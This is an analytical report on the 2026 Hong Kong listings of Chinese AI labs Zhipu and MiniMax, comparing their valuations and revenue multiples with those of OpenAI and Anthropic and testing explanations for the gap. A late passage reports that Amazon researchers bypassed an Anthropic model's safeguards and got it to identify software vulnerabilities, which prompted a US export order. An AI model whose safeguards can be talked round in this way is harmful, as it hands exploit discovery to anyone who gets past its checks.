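Zhipu's ARR covers only its cloud platform. Its founder, Tang Jie, told staff that this figure had risen from RMB20 million to more than RMB500 million in about ten months, according to *First week of Z.ai and MiniMax's IPOs* in aiproem, a newsletter on Chinese AI. Dividing Zhipu's whole value by this ARR gives a multiple of about 128, which is too high because it ignores the on-premise business that still brought in most of the company's revenue. The table's estimate of 62 adds the RMB534 million that Zhipu earned from on-premise deployment in 2025. It assumes no further growth in that business, which had just doubled in a year, so the true multiple was probably lower.

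### How firm the comparison is

MiniMax is more expensive than both American labs on each of these measures, but Zhipu and Anthropic are close enough that small changes could reverse their order.

The comparison depends most on which day's share price is used. At its offer price, Zhipu was worth 64 times its 2025 revenue, well below Anthropic's 76. Its multiple rose to 73 by the close of its first trading day, a Thursday, passed Anthropic's on the second day, and reached about 113 by the following Monday. In two trading days, Zhipu went from slightly cheaper than Anthropic to more expensive, though neither business had changed. If Anthropic was still worth US$183 billion, however, its multiple was only 40, and Zhipu was more expensive even at the offer price.

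Anthropic's multiple also depends on how it counts revenue. When customers buy its models through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts everything they pay as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a cost, according to Sacra. OpenAI counts only the part it keeps. OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue and raise its multiple. With that method, Anthropic's multiple would have been higher than Zhipu's on 9 January if the cloud companies' cut was more than about 13% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

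Comparing valuations with gross profit instead of revenue could also change the order. Zhipu's gross profit for 2025 was RMB297 million, or 41% of revenue, so investors paid about US$215 per dollar of gross profit. Anthropic would have been more expensive than Zhipu by this measure if its gross margin was below about 35%. MiniMax again looks extremely expensive, at around US$760 per dollar of gross profit if its full-year margin matched the 23.3% of its first nine months.

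The figures available to investors in January made the Chinese premium look larger than it was. Based on the twelve-month revenue in their prospectuses, Zhipu was valued at roughly 138 times revenue and MiniMax at roughly 215 times. For the American companies, investors mostly had ARR. Around this time, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue had topped US$20 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Comparing Zhipu's revenue multiple of 138 with Anthropic's ARR multiple of 39 makes Zhipu look 3.5 times as expensive. When the same measure is used for both companies, Zhipu's premium was 16% on 2025 revenue and about 60% on ARR.

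An investor could not have used any of these multiples to decide which stock to buy. Anthropic's ARR reached US$47 billion in May, according to Fortune's June article, so its January valuation was only about seven times its May ARR. For Zhipu's January valuation to be the same multiple of its May ARR, that ARR would have had to reach about US$1.2 billion.

### What people concluded that week

Before trading began, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challengers Test Appetite for China AI With Twin IPOs* (2026) called the listings a "litmus test" of whether investors believed Chinese AI companies could compete globally. Most commentators thought the companies had passed.

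Xu quotes HSBC analysts who saw strong demand for AI and expected Chinese businesses to begin moving their spending from models and computing power to applications in 2026. In *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*, Yu reports that Steven Leung of the broker UOB Kay Hian thought both speculators and long-term institutions were buying, and that some money might be leaving American stocks because of worries about an AI bubble. Marvin Chen of Bloomberg Intelligence was more cautious, saying that it was still early for Chinese AI and that investors might find it hard to tell winners from losers.

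The two companies' shares had already performed very differently on their first days. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that MiniMax's consumer apps appealed to investors looking for fast growth, while Zhipu's government and business customers seemed safer but duller. That explanation is reasonable for Thursday and Friday but fits Monday less well, when Zhipu rose twice as fast as MiniMax.

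Other observers thought the prices were too high. The Information ran an article headlined "Behind the Sky-High Valuation of China's AI IPOs", which covered the two labs and four Chinese chip designers that had listed since December. Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, saw optimism about Chinese AI in the demand for shares but did not expect either company to make a profit soon. According to *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (Wang and Forster, 2026), he said there was a bubble but distinguished it from "bubble risk". The consultant Shengyun Lu told Wang and Forster that the companies' early investors were also looking for a way to sell.

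The most specific doubts came from brokers' valuations. Soochow Securities valued Zhipu at about HK$51 billion, or 30 times the revenue it expected for 2026, according to Caixin Global. That implies a revenue forecast of HK$1.7 billion (about US$218 million), roughly double the 2025 figure. Citic Securities valued MiniMax at about HK$53 billion in a report dated 8 January, using OpenAI and Anthropic as comparisons. Both valuations were within 4% of the companies' values at their offer prices. Investors valued MiniMax at about twice Citic's figure on its first day of trading, and at more than twice that figure by 12 January. By then, Zhipu's market value was at least 76% above Soochow's figure.

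People who thought the Chinese labs were cheap mostly compared total valuations. Some investors told aiproem that if OpenAI was worth about US$800 billion and Anthropic US$350 billion, then US$5 billion to US$10 billion seemed fair for a "second-tier" lab. They thought Zhipu or MiniMax had only a slim chance of becoming China's best research lab, but one worth betting on.

This argument doesn't use revenue at all. It treats the shares as something like a lottery ticket. Suppose that a Chinese lab will either become as valuable as Anthropic was in January or end up worthless. Ignoring the wait and any new shares issued along the way, a price of US$10 billion is fair if the chance of success is

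10 ÷ 350 ≈ 2.9%.

To justify its US$14 billion valuation, MiniMax needed a 4% chance of becoming worth as much as Anthropic. That low threshold probably helps explain why investors were comfortable paying 177 times revenue. But leading the Chinese market would not necessarily make a lab worth that much. Wang and Forster cite a Frost & Sullivan forecast that the whole Chinese market for large language models would reach only US$14.5 billion a year by 2030, so a winner would need to sell a great deal abroad, as MiniMax already did.

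By 23 January, Zhipu was worth about US$11 billion and MiniMax about US$15 billion, according to Chanavat, Zhu and Schwyn (2026) in *China shows the way for LLM listings*, a marketing note from the Swiss asset manager Pictet. They took the strong demand and lasting gains as evidence that fast-growing AI stocks were scarce and that more listings would follow. Pictet was promoting private investments in Chinese technology, so it had an interest in the listings looking successful.

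Moonshot AI, a Beijing lab and one of the companies' closest rivals, preferred to stay private. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff on 31 December that AI startups could still raise money more efficiently in private markets, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Moonshot had just raised more than US$500 million from private investors, nearly as much as Zhipu raised in its offering, and held over RMB10 billion in cash.

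## Explanations offered for the gap in early 2026

Investors and analysts gave several reasons why Zhipu and MiniMax were worth so much less than OpenAI and Anthropic: smaller revenue, less computing power, competition from China's large technology companies, limits on who could invest, and a shortage of private capital in China. These explanations overlap. For example, a lab's revenue might be small because it is short of chips.

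Some of these causes would reduce a lab's revenue, while others would reduce its revenue multiple, the amount investors pay for each dollar of revenue. In January the Chinese labs had very low revenue but high multiples, so the causes that reduce revenue fit the evidence better.

### Smaller revenue

Chinese AI companies were worth far less than their American rivals partly because they had less commercial success, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (May 2026). In January, lower revenue accounted for the whole gap. At Anthropic's multiple of 76 times revenue, Zhipu would have been worth US$7.8 billion instead of US$9 billion, and MiniMax US$6 billion instead of US$14 billion.

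Before the listings, the Chinese labs could look cheap. Asia Tech Review's *China's top AI startups aren't making much money at all* put each lab's valuation at US$4 billion and said investors were getting better multiples than at OpenAI or Anthropic. That was true on 2024 revenue, but those figures were badly out of date by late 2025. The article also put Anthropic's 2024 revenue at US$1 billion. The table instead uses US$386 million, which is implied by Anthropic's 2025 revenue of US$4.59 billion and growth of 1,088%.

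| | Zhipu | MiniMax | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private valuation, late 2025 (US$ billion) | 4 | 4 | 500 | 183 |
| 2024 revenue (US$ million) | 44 | 31 | 3,700 | 386 |
| Multiple of 2024 revenue | 90 | 131 | 135 | 474 |
| Multiple of 2025 revenue | 39 | 51 | 38 | 40 |

Private investors valued Zhipu, OpenAI and Anthropic at similar multiples of 2025 revenue, and MiniMax at a somewhat higher one. Asia Tech Review used the US$800 billion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking, which would raise OpenAI's multiple to 61. With either valuation for OpenAI, the large premium on the two Chinese labs in January appeared only when they listed.

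Zhipu's and MiniMax's low revenue can't fully explain the gap, because something must have kept it low. Chinese AI apps in general also earned little. Only four of the 100 private-company AI apps with the highest ARR in August 2025 were Chinese, and they earned 1.23% of the US$36.4 billion total, according to research described in The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money*. OpenAI and Anthropic earned about two-thirds of that total, but even without them the Chinese share would have been under 4%. The figures are estimates, based partly on how many visitors each app's website sent to payment pages, and they exclude apps from listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

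Rui Ma, whose consultancy Tech Buzz China co-wrote the research, said that Chinese startups had focused on quick sources of revenue such as public-sector projects. Winning customers around the world takes much more capital, which was harder to raise in China. This explanation fits Zhipu well but not MiniMax, which earned most of its revenue abroad and still had less total revenue than Zhipu.

### Less computing power

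Shortly after Zhipu's listing, Tang Jie told a conference in Beijing that China's gap with the United States in AI "may actually be widening", according to GPS Daily's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*. Zhipu and Alibaba named a lack of computing power as a major cause of that gap.

US export controls bar Nvidia, AMD and Intel from selling their most advanced chips to China. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands also restrict exports of the machines needed to make such chips, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) by BOFIT, a research unit of the Bank of Finland.

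American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group. The study also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China had 15%. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which covers a different set of companies, projects Chinese spending of US$139 billion in 2026, about 17% of the American figure of roughly US$800 billion.

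A shortage of computing power could lower a lab's value by making its models worse. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters (the learned numbers a model uses to produce each piece of text), while Chinese labs could only train models with tens of billions. He said a lab with fewer chips also runs fewer experiments, so its researchers learn less and the best ones move to better-equipped rivals.

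A lab with weaker models may in turn lose its best customers. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that the most capable models matter less in consumer products than in business ones, where greater intelligence raises productivity and profits. Goujon and colleagues, using an index that combines more than 50 tests, reported that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. A lag of a few months may not matter to someone chatting with a Talkie character, but it could lose Zhipu a contract for difficult programming work.

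A lab also needs chips to serve its customers. If demand for its API exceeds what its computers can process, it has to turn customers away, slow the service or raise prices. *Part II*, a later article in the newsletter AI Proem, describes this lack of computing capacity as the main limit on Chinese labs' API revenue. The newsletter's contacts said that Zhipu had offered its model free on one coding platform for a week, then started charging because it couldn't sustain the load.

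The effect of export controls is hard to separate from that of a lack of money, but Tencent is a useful comparison because it is rich. Its capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble obtaining AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. If Tencent couldn't buy enough chips, Zhipu and MiniMax probably couldn't have either, even if they had raised more money.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that Chinese models got closer to American ones while the spending gap doubled. Goujon and colleagues attribute the progress to more efficient methods and several ways around the controls. Chinese labs rented servers abroad, trained on the outputs of American models (distillation) and in some cases used smuggled chips. The US government could close some of these routes, so an investor might reasonably pay less for a lab that depends on them. But that would lower the lab's revenue multiple,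 and Zhipu and MiniMax both had high multiples in January.

National spending figures don't show how much computing power either lab had, because much larger companies, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, account for most of China's total. Zhipu was also partly protected from the chip shortage because its on-premise customers supply their own computers. The shortage therefore seems more likely to limit Zhipu's future API sales than to have caused its low revenue in 2025, when its business was still mainly on-premise.

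### Competition from large Chinese companies

In The Information, Osawa wrote that the two labs' prospectuses showed how hard things are for smaller AI companies that have no older business to bring in cash. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI with income from advertising, shopping and games. ByteDance planned to spend more than RMB160 billion on AI-related purchases in 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in KrASIA's *After tech giants, a new cohort of "AI tigers" finds footing*. That is about 50 times Zhipu's annual research spending at its early 2025 rate.

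A large company can afford to give away what a small lab wants to sell. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao was free, and its users could make videos in the app with ByteDance's Seedance model. ByteDance and Alibaba had earlier given away workplace software similar to Slack, which helps explain why software companies have found it hard to charge in China. AI Proem expects the same to happen with AI, and the price war that DeepSeek started in 2024 had already wiped out Zhipu's cloud margin.

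Large companies can also outbid small labs for computing power. The newsletter's contacts said that ByteDance was buying chips promised to other customers and paying the penalties suppliers owed for breaking those contracts. Some startups reportedly ended up with fewer chips than before. These accounts are second-hand, but they fit a market in which even Tencent was short of chips. They also make it hard to separate the effects of competition and export controls, since a chip shortage most hurts the buyers with the least money.

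ByteDance reportedly aimed for RMB10 billion in revenue from large models in 2026, about 14 times Zhipu's total revenue for 2025. Even so, no company dominated the Chinese market in 2024. Zhipu was one of the top five sellers listed in its prospectus, with 6.6% of the market. The other four were established technology companies, and the largest had only 9.4%. Zhipu argues in its prospectus that some businesses don't want to buy AI from a technology giant that competes with them. Government customers may also care more about reliability than about the lowest price, which should help Zhipu keep them.

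MiniMax was less exposed to domestic competition than Zhipu because customers outside China supplied 73% of its revenue. On 9 January, investors paid twice as much per dollar of MiniMax's revenue as per dollar of Zhipu's, which is consistent with domestic competition being the main reason for low valuations. MiniMax's faster growth and consumer business could also account for the difference.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have rich rivals, notably Google, which sells its own models. Large companies in both countries have also funded the labs they compete with. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, while Alibaba and Tencent backed both Zhipu and MiniMax. China probably differs mainly in how readily its large companies cut prices to zero. Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026) reports that Zhipu's chairman expected Chinese labs' expansion abroad to force American labs into a price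 war as well. If that happened, competition would lower valuations on both sides.

Subsidies also have limits. In 2025, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together generated RMB170 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. In the first half of 2026, they used RMB16 billion more than they brought in, according to Rhodium Group. It attributes the shortfall to AI spending and notes that weak household consumption was also reducing income from shopping and advertising.

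### US limits on investors

Two sets of American rules affected who could invest in the labs. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to named organisations, and a Treasury Department rule restricts American investment in Chinese technology.

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine affiliates to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) states that they advance China's military modernisation by developing advanced AI. Exporters need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials refuse applications by default. In a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs, Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business.

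The restriction on buying shares comes from the U.S. Treasury rule, not the Entity List itself. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Long-Awaited U.S. Outbound Investment Regime Published, Will Become Effective January 2, 2025* (2024). It requires Americans to report some investments and prohibits others. Morrison Foerster's *Up and Running* explains that an investment Americans would otherwise only have to report becomes illegal if the company is on the Entity List.

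The rule may also deter investors from deals it allows. It doesn't name the companies it covers, so American investors must make their own "reasonable and diligent inquiry", according to Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule Regulating Outbound Investment to Protect National Security*. A cautious fund might decide that a small stake in a Chinese lab isn't worth the legal work. With fewer bidders, the lab would have to accept a lower price.

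But the rule exempts publicly traded securities, which Americans may buy in any country without notifying the Treasury, according to the National Law Review. They could therefore buy Zhipu's shares once trading began in Hong Kong, but not before. Zhipu's notice of 19 December 2025 barred sales to "United States persons" as the Treasury rule defines them, presumably because shares in an offering are not yet publicly traded. MiniMax, which was not on the Entity List, let large American institutions take part in its offering.

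The offer prices valued Zhipu and MiniMax at about HK$51 billion each. If the loss of American buyers had a large effect on price, Zhipu should have been cheaper. Relative to 2025 revenue it was, but only slightly, at 64 times compared with 83. The difference became much larger once trading began, when Americans were free to buy either stock.

China Innovation Watch attributes investors' preference for MiniMax to Zhipu's place on the Entity List and the appeal of fast-growing consumer businesses. First-day prices can't show how much each factor mattered. Even if every investor could buy Zhipu's stock, the Entity List could still reduce the company's value by making foreign customers and chip suppliers wary.

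A general shortage of buyers is a less plausible explanation. International investors ordered more than 36 times the MiniMax shares offered to them, according to Caixin's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026). Caixin also reported before Zhipu's listing that its cornerstone investors included Chinese institutions such as the insurer Taikang Life and the Shanghai fund manager Gaoyi. Because so few of Zhipu's shares were free to trade, a fairly small group of buyers could support the price without any American money.

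Some restrictions came from the Chinese side. When DeepSeek sought outside money in the spring of 2026, market participants told Caixin that the round was closed to foreign investors, which would have excluded Americans even if the Treasury had allowed them to invest.

### The general discount on Chinese shares

Investors may also pay less for Chinese companies in general because of political and legal risks. In March 2026 Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune (2026) that China was "the big winner in this tech war" and listed valuation first among its advantages, evidently because he thought Chinese technology shares were cheap.

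Investors apply a discount like this by demanding a higher return. In Damodaran's textbook example, raising the required return by two percentage points reduces a company's value by 40%. A 40% discount to Anthropic's January multiple would have valued Zhipu at about 46 times revenue, or US$4.7 billion, but investors paid nearly twice that.

The discount may still have existed, hidden by a shortage of similar shares. Most Chinese models belong to large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, so investors who want to own only a model developer have very few choices. An investment manager at Fosun Asset Management told Caixin that this scarcity was adding to the excitement about Zhipu and MiniMax and increasing the risk of mispricing. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so stock market investors worldwide also had few choices.

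Chinese shares were also less depressed than in 2024. Hong Kong's main index of mainland companies had risen more than 50% from its low that year, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, a report by the data company PitchBook (Tng and George, 2026). The report describes this recovery as one reason so many AI companies listed in January. A general discount on Chinese companies therefore probably affected the labs' private valuations in 2024 more than their share prices in 2026.

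### Scarce private capital

Venture investment in Chinese AI companies fell from US$23.3 billion in 2021 to US$7.8 billion in 2023, then recovered to US$10.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 total, spread over 1,013 deals, was about what Anthropic alone was trying to raise in January 2026. Investment in young companies fell by a larger percentage, from US$10.4 billion in 2021 to US$3.3 billion in 2025.

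American investment rules can't have caused the collapse, which happened before they took effect. Foreign money was also too small a share of the total to explain it. Deals with any foreign investor made up at most 10% of the value in 2021 and 3.7% in 2023, so they account for only about US$2 billion of the US$15.5 billion fall. Rui Ma told The Star that many Chinese investors no longer considered AI software startups and that other fields, such as robotics, had attracted interest. Rhodium Group expects state money to remain focused on chips, so it was unlikely to make up the shortfall.

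Scarce capital could lower a lab's valuation in two ways. A lab with few bidders has to accept a lower price, which becomes the starting point for negotiating the next round and eventually the listing. A lab that raises less money can also buy less computing power and hire fewer people, so it earns less later. By the end of 2024, most of China's leading AI startups were planning to list because private investors couldn't keep paying a higher price in every round, according to reporting summarised by aiproem.

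MiniMax does not appear to have been short of money early on, and its low starting valuation was partly its founders' choice. When the company was founded, the investment firm Hillhouse gave them a contract with the valuation left blank. They asked for US$30 million at a valuation of US$200 million and turned down offers of more money at a higher valuation. In early 2023 they raised US$260 million at a valuation of US$1.16 billion and took only US$50 million from Tencent, which had wanted to invest more. A year later, MiniMax was valued at US$2.55 billion.

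Moonshot AI's valuation rose from US$2.5 billion in February 2024 to US$10 billion in January 2026, according to Tng and George. That was between the valuations of Zhipu and MiniMax, although Moonshot was not listed. By May, Caixin was reporting that some Chinese AI companies were running several funding rounds at once.

The shortage of capital seems to have limited how much the labs could raise more than it lowered their valuations relative to revenue. Late in 2025, private investors valued Zhipu at about the same multiple of that year's revenue as Anthropic. But with much less money to spend, Zhipu had little chance of matching Anthropic's growth.

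### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different things about later prices, even though they all predict that the Chinese labs would start out small.

| Explanation | What should happen to revenue multiples | What should change the size gap |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller revenue | Stay broadly similar in the two countries | Faster or slower sales growth than at the American labs |
| Less computing power | Stay low if investors expect a shortage of chips to limit growth | Looser or tighter US export controls |
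| Competition at home | Stay lower for revenue earned in China than for revenue earned abroad | Price cuts or free products from large Chinese companies |
| US limits on investors | Stay low, especially for Zhipu | New rules on who may invest |
| Discount on Chinese shares | Stay low for Chinese technology companies in general | A rise or fall in the whole Chinese market |
| Scarce private capital | Start low, then rise as new money arrives | Large share sales after listing, and higher valuations for unlisted labs |

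If valuations depend on revenue, the gap should have widened quickly at 2025 growth rates. If every company repeated its 2025 growth in 2026, Anthropic's revenue would grow almost twelvefold, Zhipu's 2.3-fold and MiniMax's 2.6-fold. At unchanged revenue multiples, Zhipu would fall from 2.6% of Anthropic's value to 0.5% in a year, and MiniMax from 4% to 0.9%. For the gap to narrow, the Chinese labs would need either much faster growth or a further rise in their already high multiples.

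API prices help distinguish a shortage of computing power from competition as explanations for the gap. A lab that is short of chips but has plenty of customers can raise its prices, while a lab competing with free products has to cut them. Rising prices would therefore count against the competition explanation if sales were growing rapidly, and would suggest that the lab had run out of computing power if sales were growing slowly.

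If a shortage of eligible buyers or a general discount on Chinese shares explained the gap, the Chinese labs would have low multiples as well as small total values. Their multiples in January were not low, which contradicts both explanations unless the tiny free float was pushing prices up enough to hide the effect. The expiry of the cornerstone investors' lock-ups in July would test this. If scarce stock had been hiding a discount, Zhipu's multiple should fall around then without bad news about its business, and settle below those of the American labs.

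## February to June 2026: Zhipu rises past HK$1 trillion

On 22 June 2026 Zhipu's shares closed at HK$2,410, nearly 21 times their January offer price, which made the company worth HK$1.07 trillion. MiniMax rose faster until March, then lost more than half its value. Each company had been worth HK$51 billion at its offer price, and the two had similar revenue in 2025, so most of the difference between their valuations in June came from how much investors would pay per dollar of revenue.

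### MiniMax's peak and the 2025 results

New models helped set off the first rally. On 12 February Zhipu's shares rose 29% to HK$402 after it released GLM-5, an open-weights model for programming and for agents (AI systems that work through long tasks on their own). Lv (2026) noted in *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* that the price had more than tripled since the first day of trading.

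MiniMax's shares climbed further, peaking in March at HK$1,330, eight times the offer price, according to Huxiu's *同为大模型，为何智谱万亿，Minimax却腰斩？* (2026), an article on why the two companies diverged. At that price, MiniMax was worth more than HK$410 billion, or about US$53 billion. Anthropic had raised US$30 billion in February at a post-money valuation of US$380 billion, according to Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (2026). MiniMax was therefore worth 14% as much as Anthropic, up from 4% in January. Its valuation was about 670 times its 2025 revenue.

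Both companies published their first annual results as listed companies in March. Zhipu's figures below come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and MiniMax's come from its 2 March results release (MiniMax, 2026).

| 2025 | Zhipu (RMB million) | MiniMax (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724.3 | 79.0 |
| Revenue growth | 132% | 159% |
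| Gross margin | 41.0% (2024: 56.3%) | 25.4% (2024: 12.2%) |
| Research spending | 3,180 | 253 |
| Net loss | 4,718 | 1,872 |
| Adjusted net loss | 3,182 | 251 |
| Adjusted net loss ÷ revenue | 4.4 | 3.2 |

The adjusted losses leave out share awards, listing costs and the accounting charge on preferred shares. Such charges made up US$1.59 billion of MiniMax's net loss.

MiniMax had the better year on most of these measures. Its revenue beat analysts' average forecast of US$71.4 million, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). Its adjusted loss barely grew, partly because it cut selling costs by 40%. Zhipu's revenue narrowly missed forecasts and its adjusted loss rose 29%, yet its shares jumped as much as 35% the day after it reported, according to China Daily (2026).

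Investors were probably looking at Zhipu's cloud business, whose revenue had nearly quadrupled to RMB190 million. Chief executive Zhang Peng told reporters he expected "exponential growth" there and said Zhipu was measuring its commercial progress against Anthropic's. The cloud margin, slightly negative in the first half of 2025, was 18.9% for the full year, which implies about 22% in the second half. On-premise deployment had earned all of Zhipu's gross profit in early 2025, but its margin fell from 66.0% in 2024 to 48.8% in 2025 because Zhipu put more resources into delivering each system.

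Zhipu had overtaken MiniMax by mid-April. Gordon puts Zhipu's gain since its offering at more than 570% and MiniMax's at more than 470%, which implies market values of about HK$345 billion and HK$295 billion.

### The record highs of May and June

Zhipu's shares reached HK$1,993 during trading on 28 May, taking its market capitalisation above HK$880 billion (US$112 billion), according to Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026). By the close on 12 June they had fallen 45%, to about HK$1,097. They then more than doubled in five trading days.

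The table compares both companies with Anthropic's valuation in its most recent funding round at each date. That valuation was US$350 billion in January, US$380 billion from February and US$965 billion from 28 May.

| 2026 | Zhipu share price (HK$) | MiniMax share price (HK$) | Zhipu as % of Anthropic | MiniMax as % of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January, close | 158.60 | 345 | 2.6% | 4.0% |
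| 12 February, close | 402 | – | 6% | – |
| March, MiniMax's peak | – | 1,330 | – | 14% |
| Mid-April | about 780 | about 940 | 12% | 10% |
| 28 May, day's high | 1,993 | – | 12% | – |
| 12 June, close | 1,097 | – | 6.5% | – |
| 18 June, close | 2,094 | 497.60 | 12% | 2.1% |
| 22 June, close | 2,410 | 616.50 | 14% | 2.6% |

On 22 June, Zhipu's shares rose as much as 42% to HK$2,980 before closing up 15.1%, according to Chang and Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*. The close was 19% below the peak. Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI's Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026) describes the closing price as about 2,400% above the offer price, but that gain fits the peak, and the close was about 1,970% above the offer price.

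### The new American valuations

OpenAI and Anthropic also became far more valuable in these months. On 31 March OpenAI (2026) announced that it had raised US$122 billion at a post-money valuation of US$852 billion. The total included US$35 billion from Amazon that depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised US$65 billion at a valuation of US$965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI.

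Anthropic took a first step towards listing on 1 June by submitting a confidential draft prospectus to the US securities regulator, and OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had done the same. OpenAI had not decided when to list and said "it may be a while", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026).

Private valuations can go badly out of date between funding rounds. On 28 May Zhipu was briefly worth US$112 billion, which was 29% of Anthropic's February valuation but only 12% of the one Anthropic announced that day. The table's percentages for March and April therefore probably overstate the Chinese companies' relative size, because Anthropic's revenue had grown enormously since February and no new round had yet updated its valuation.

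At the close on 22 June, Zhipu was worth about US$137 billion, or 14% of Anthropic's value and 16% of OpenAI's. MiniMax was worth about US$25 billion, or 2.6% of Anthropic's value and 2.9% of OpenAI's. MiniMax's share of OpenAI's value was almost the same as in January, but its share of Anthropic's had fallen.

Huxiu calculated that Zhipu was trading at about 500 times ARR, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. For Zhipu, it divided HK$1 trillion by the API platform's March ARR of RMB1.7 billion, or about US$246 million at the exchange rate in Mo and Chen's *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. The next table uses closing values and the companies' own revenue figures, so its multiples differ slightly from Huxiu's.

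| 22 June | Zhipu | MiniMax | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (US$ billion) | 137 | 25 | 965 | 852 |
| Latest ARR (US$ million) | 246 (March, API only) | 150 (February) | 47,000 (May) | 24,000 (March) |
| ARR multiple | 557 | 165 | 21 | 36 |
| Multiple of 2025 revenue | 1,345 | 314 | 210 | 65 |

Adding Zhipu's 2025 revenue from on-premise deployment, as in the January estimate, brings its ARR to about US$323 million, and its market value is about 425 times that.

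On that basis, Zhipu's ARR fell from about 1.6% of Anthropic's in January to 0.7% in June because Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than Zhipu's. The valuation gap still narrowed, because Zhipu's ARR multiple rose from 1.6 times Anthropic's to about 21 times.

Zhipu's ARR figure was three months old by then. The API platform's ARR had been just over RMB500 million around the turn of the year, so it had more than tripled in about a quarter. If it had tripled again by June, Zhipu's multiple would have been about 150, still seven times Anthropic's.

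### Higher prices and growing demand

Zhipu began raising prices in February, when it charged 30% more for its programming subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, and ended discounts for new customers. By March its API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. The increases were unusual after the long price war among Chinese labs.

Agents were a large part of the reason. An agent sends a model many requests to complete one job, so it uses far more tokens than a person chatting. OpenClaw, an AI agent, became a craze in China early in 2026, and Knowledge Atlas Technology says it caused a surge in token use that exceeded the available computing power from February. Zhipu launched a subscription for such agents in March and signed up 400,000 subscribers in 20 days.

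API usage grew 400% in the first quarter despite the higher prices, according to National Business Daily. Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, told the newspaper that a company that can raise prices while demand grows has become a price setter in part of its market.

Growth of 400% means five times the usage, which at 1.83 times the price would bring in about nine times the revenue, but the platform's ARR rose to at most 3.4 times its level at the turn of the year. Some of the extra usage may have come from subscribers who pay a fixed fee, or the 400% may be measured from an earlier date. ARR is the better measure of what Zhipu was earning, and it was growing by roughly 50% a month. Anthropic's ARR grew at about the same monthly rate between January and May, from a starting point more than 100 times larger.

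Zhipu's sales grew rapidly even as its prices rose, which is fairly strong evidence that domestic price competition was not the main limit on its API business. The main limit was more likely a shortage of chips.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the release of GLM-5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was offered to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models.

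Chinese accounts disagree about who made this decision. Huxiu writes that Anthropic itself barred access from outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order, received at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, that Anthropic considered a misunderstanding. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that the Commerce Department issued the order.

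The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At 2:19 p.m. Beijing time on 13 June, about nine hours after the order reached Anthropic, Zhipu announced that GLM-5.2 was available. It argued in the announcement that nobody should be able to take advanced AI away from users at any moment. Zhipu must have had the model nearly ready before the order, since preparing one takes far longer than nine hours, but it may have chosen the timing. Subscribers to the coding plan got access first. Zhipu published the weights on 17 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run and modify the model for free.

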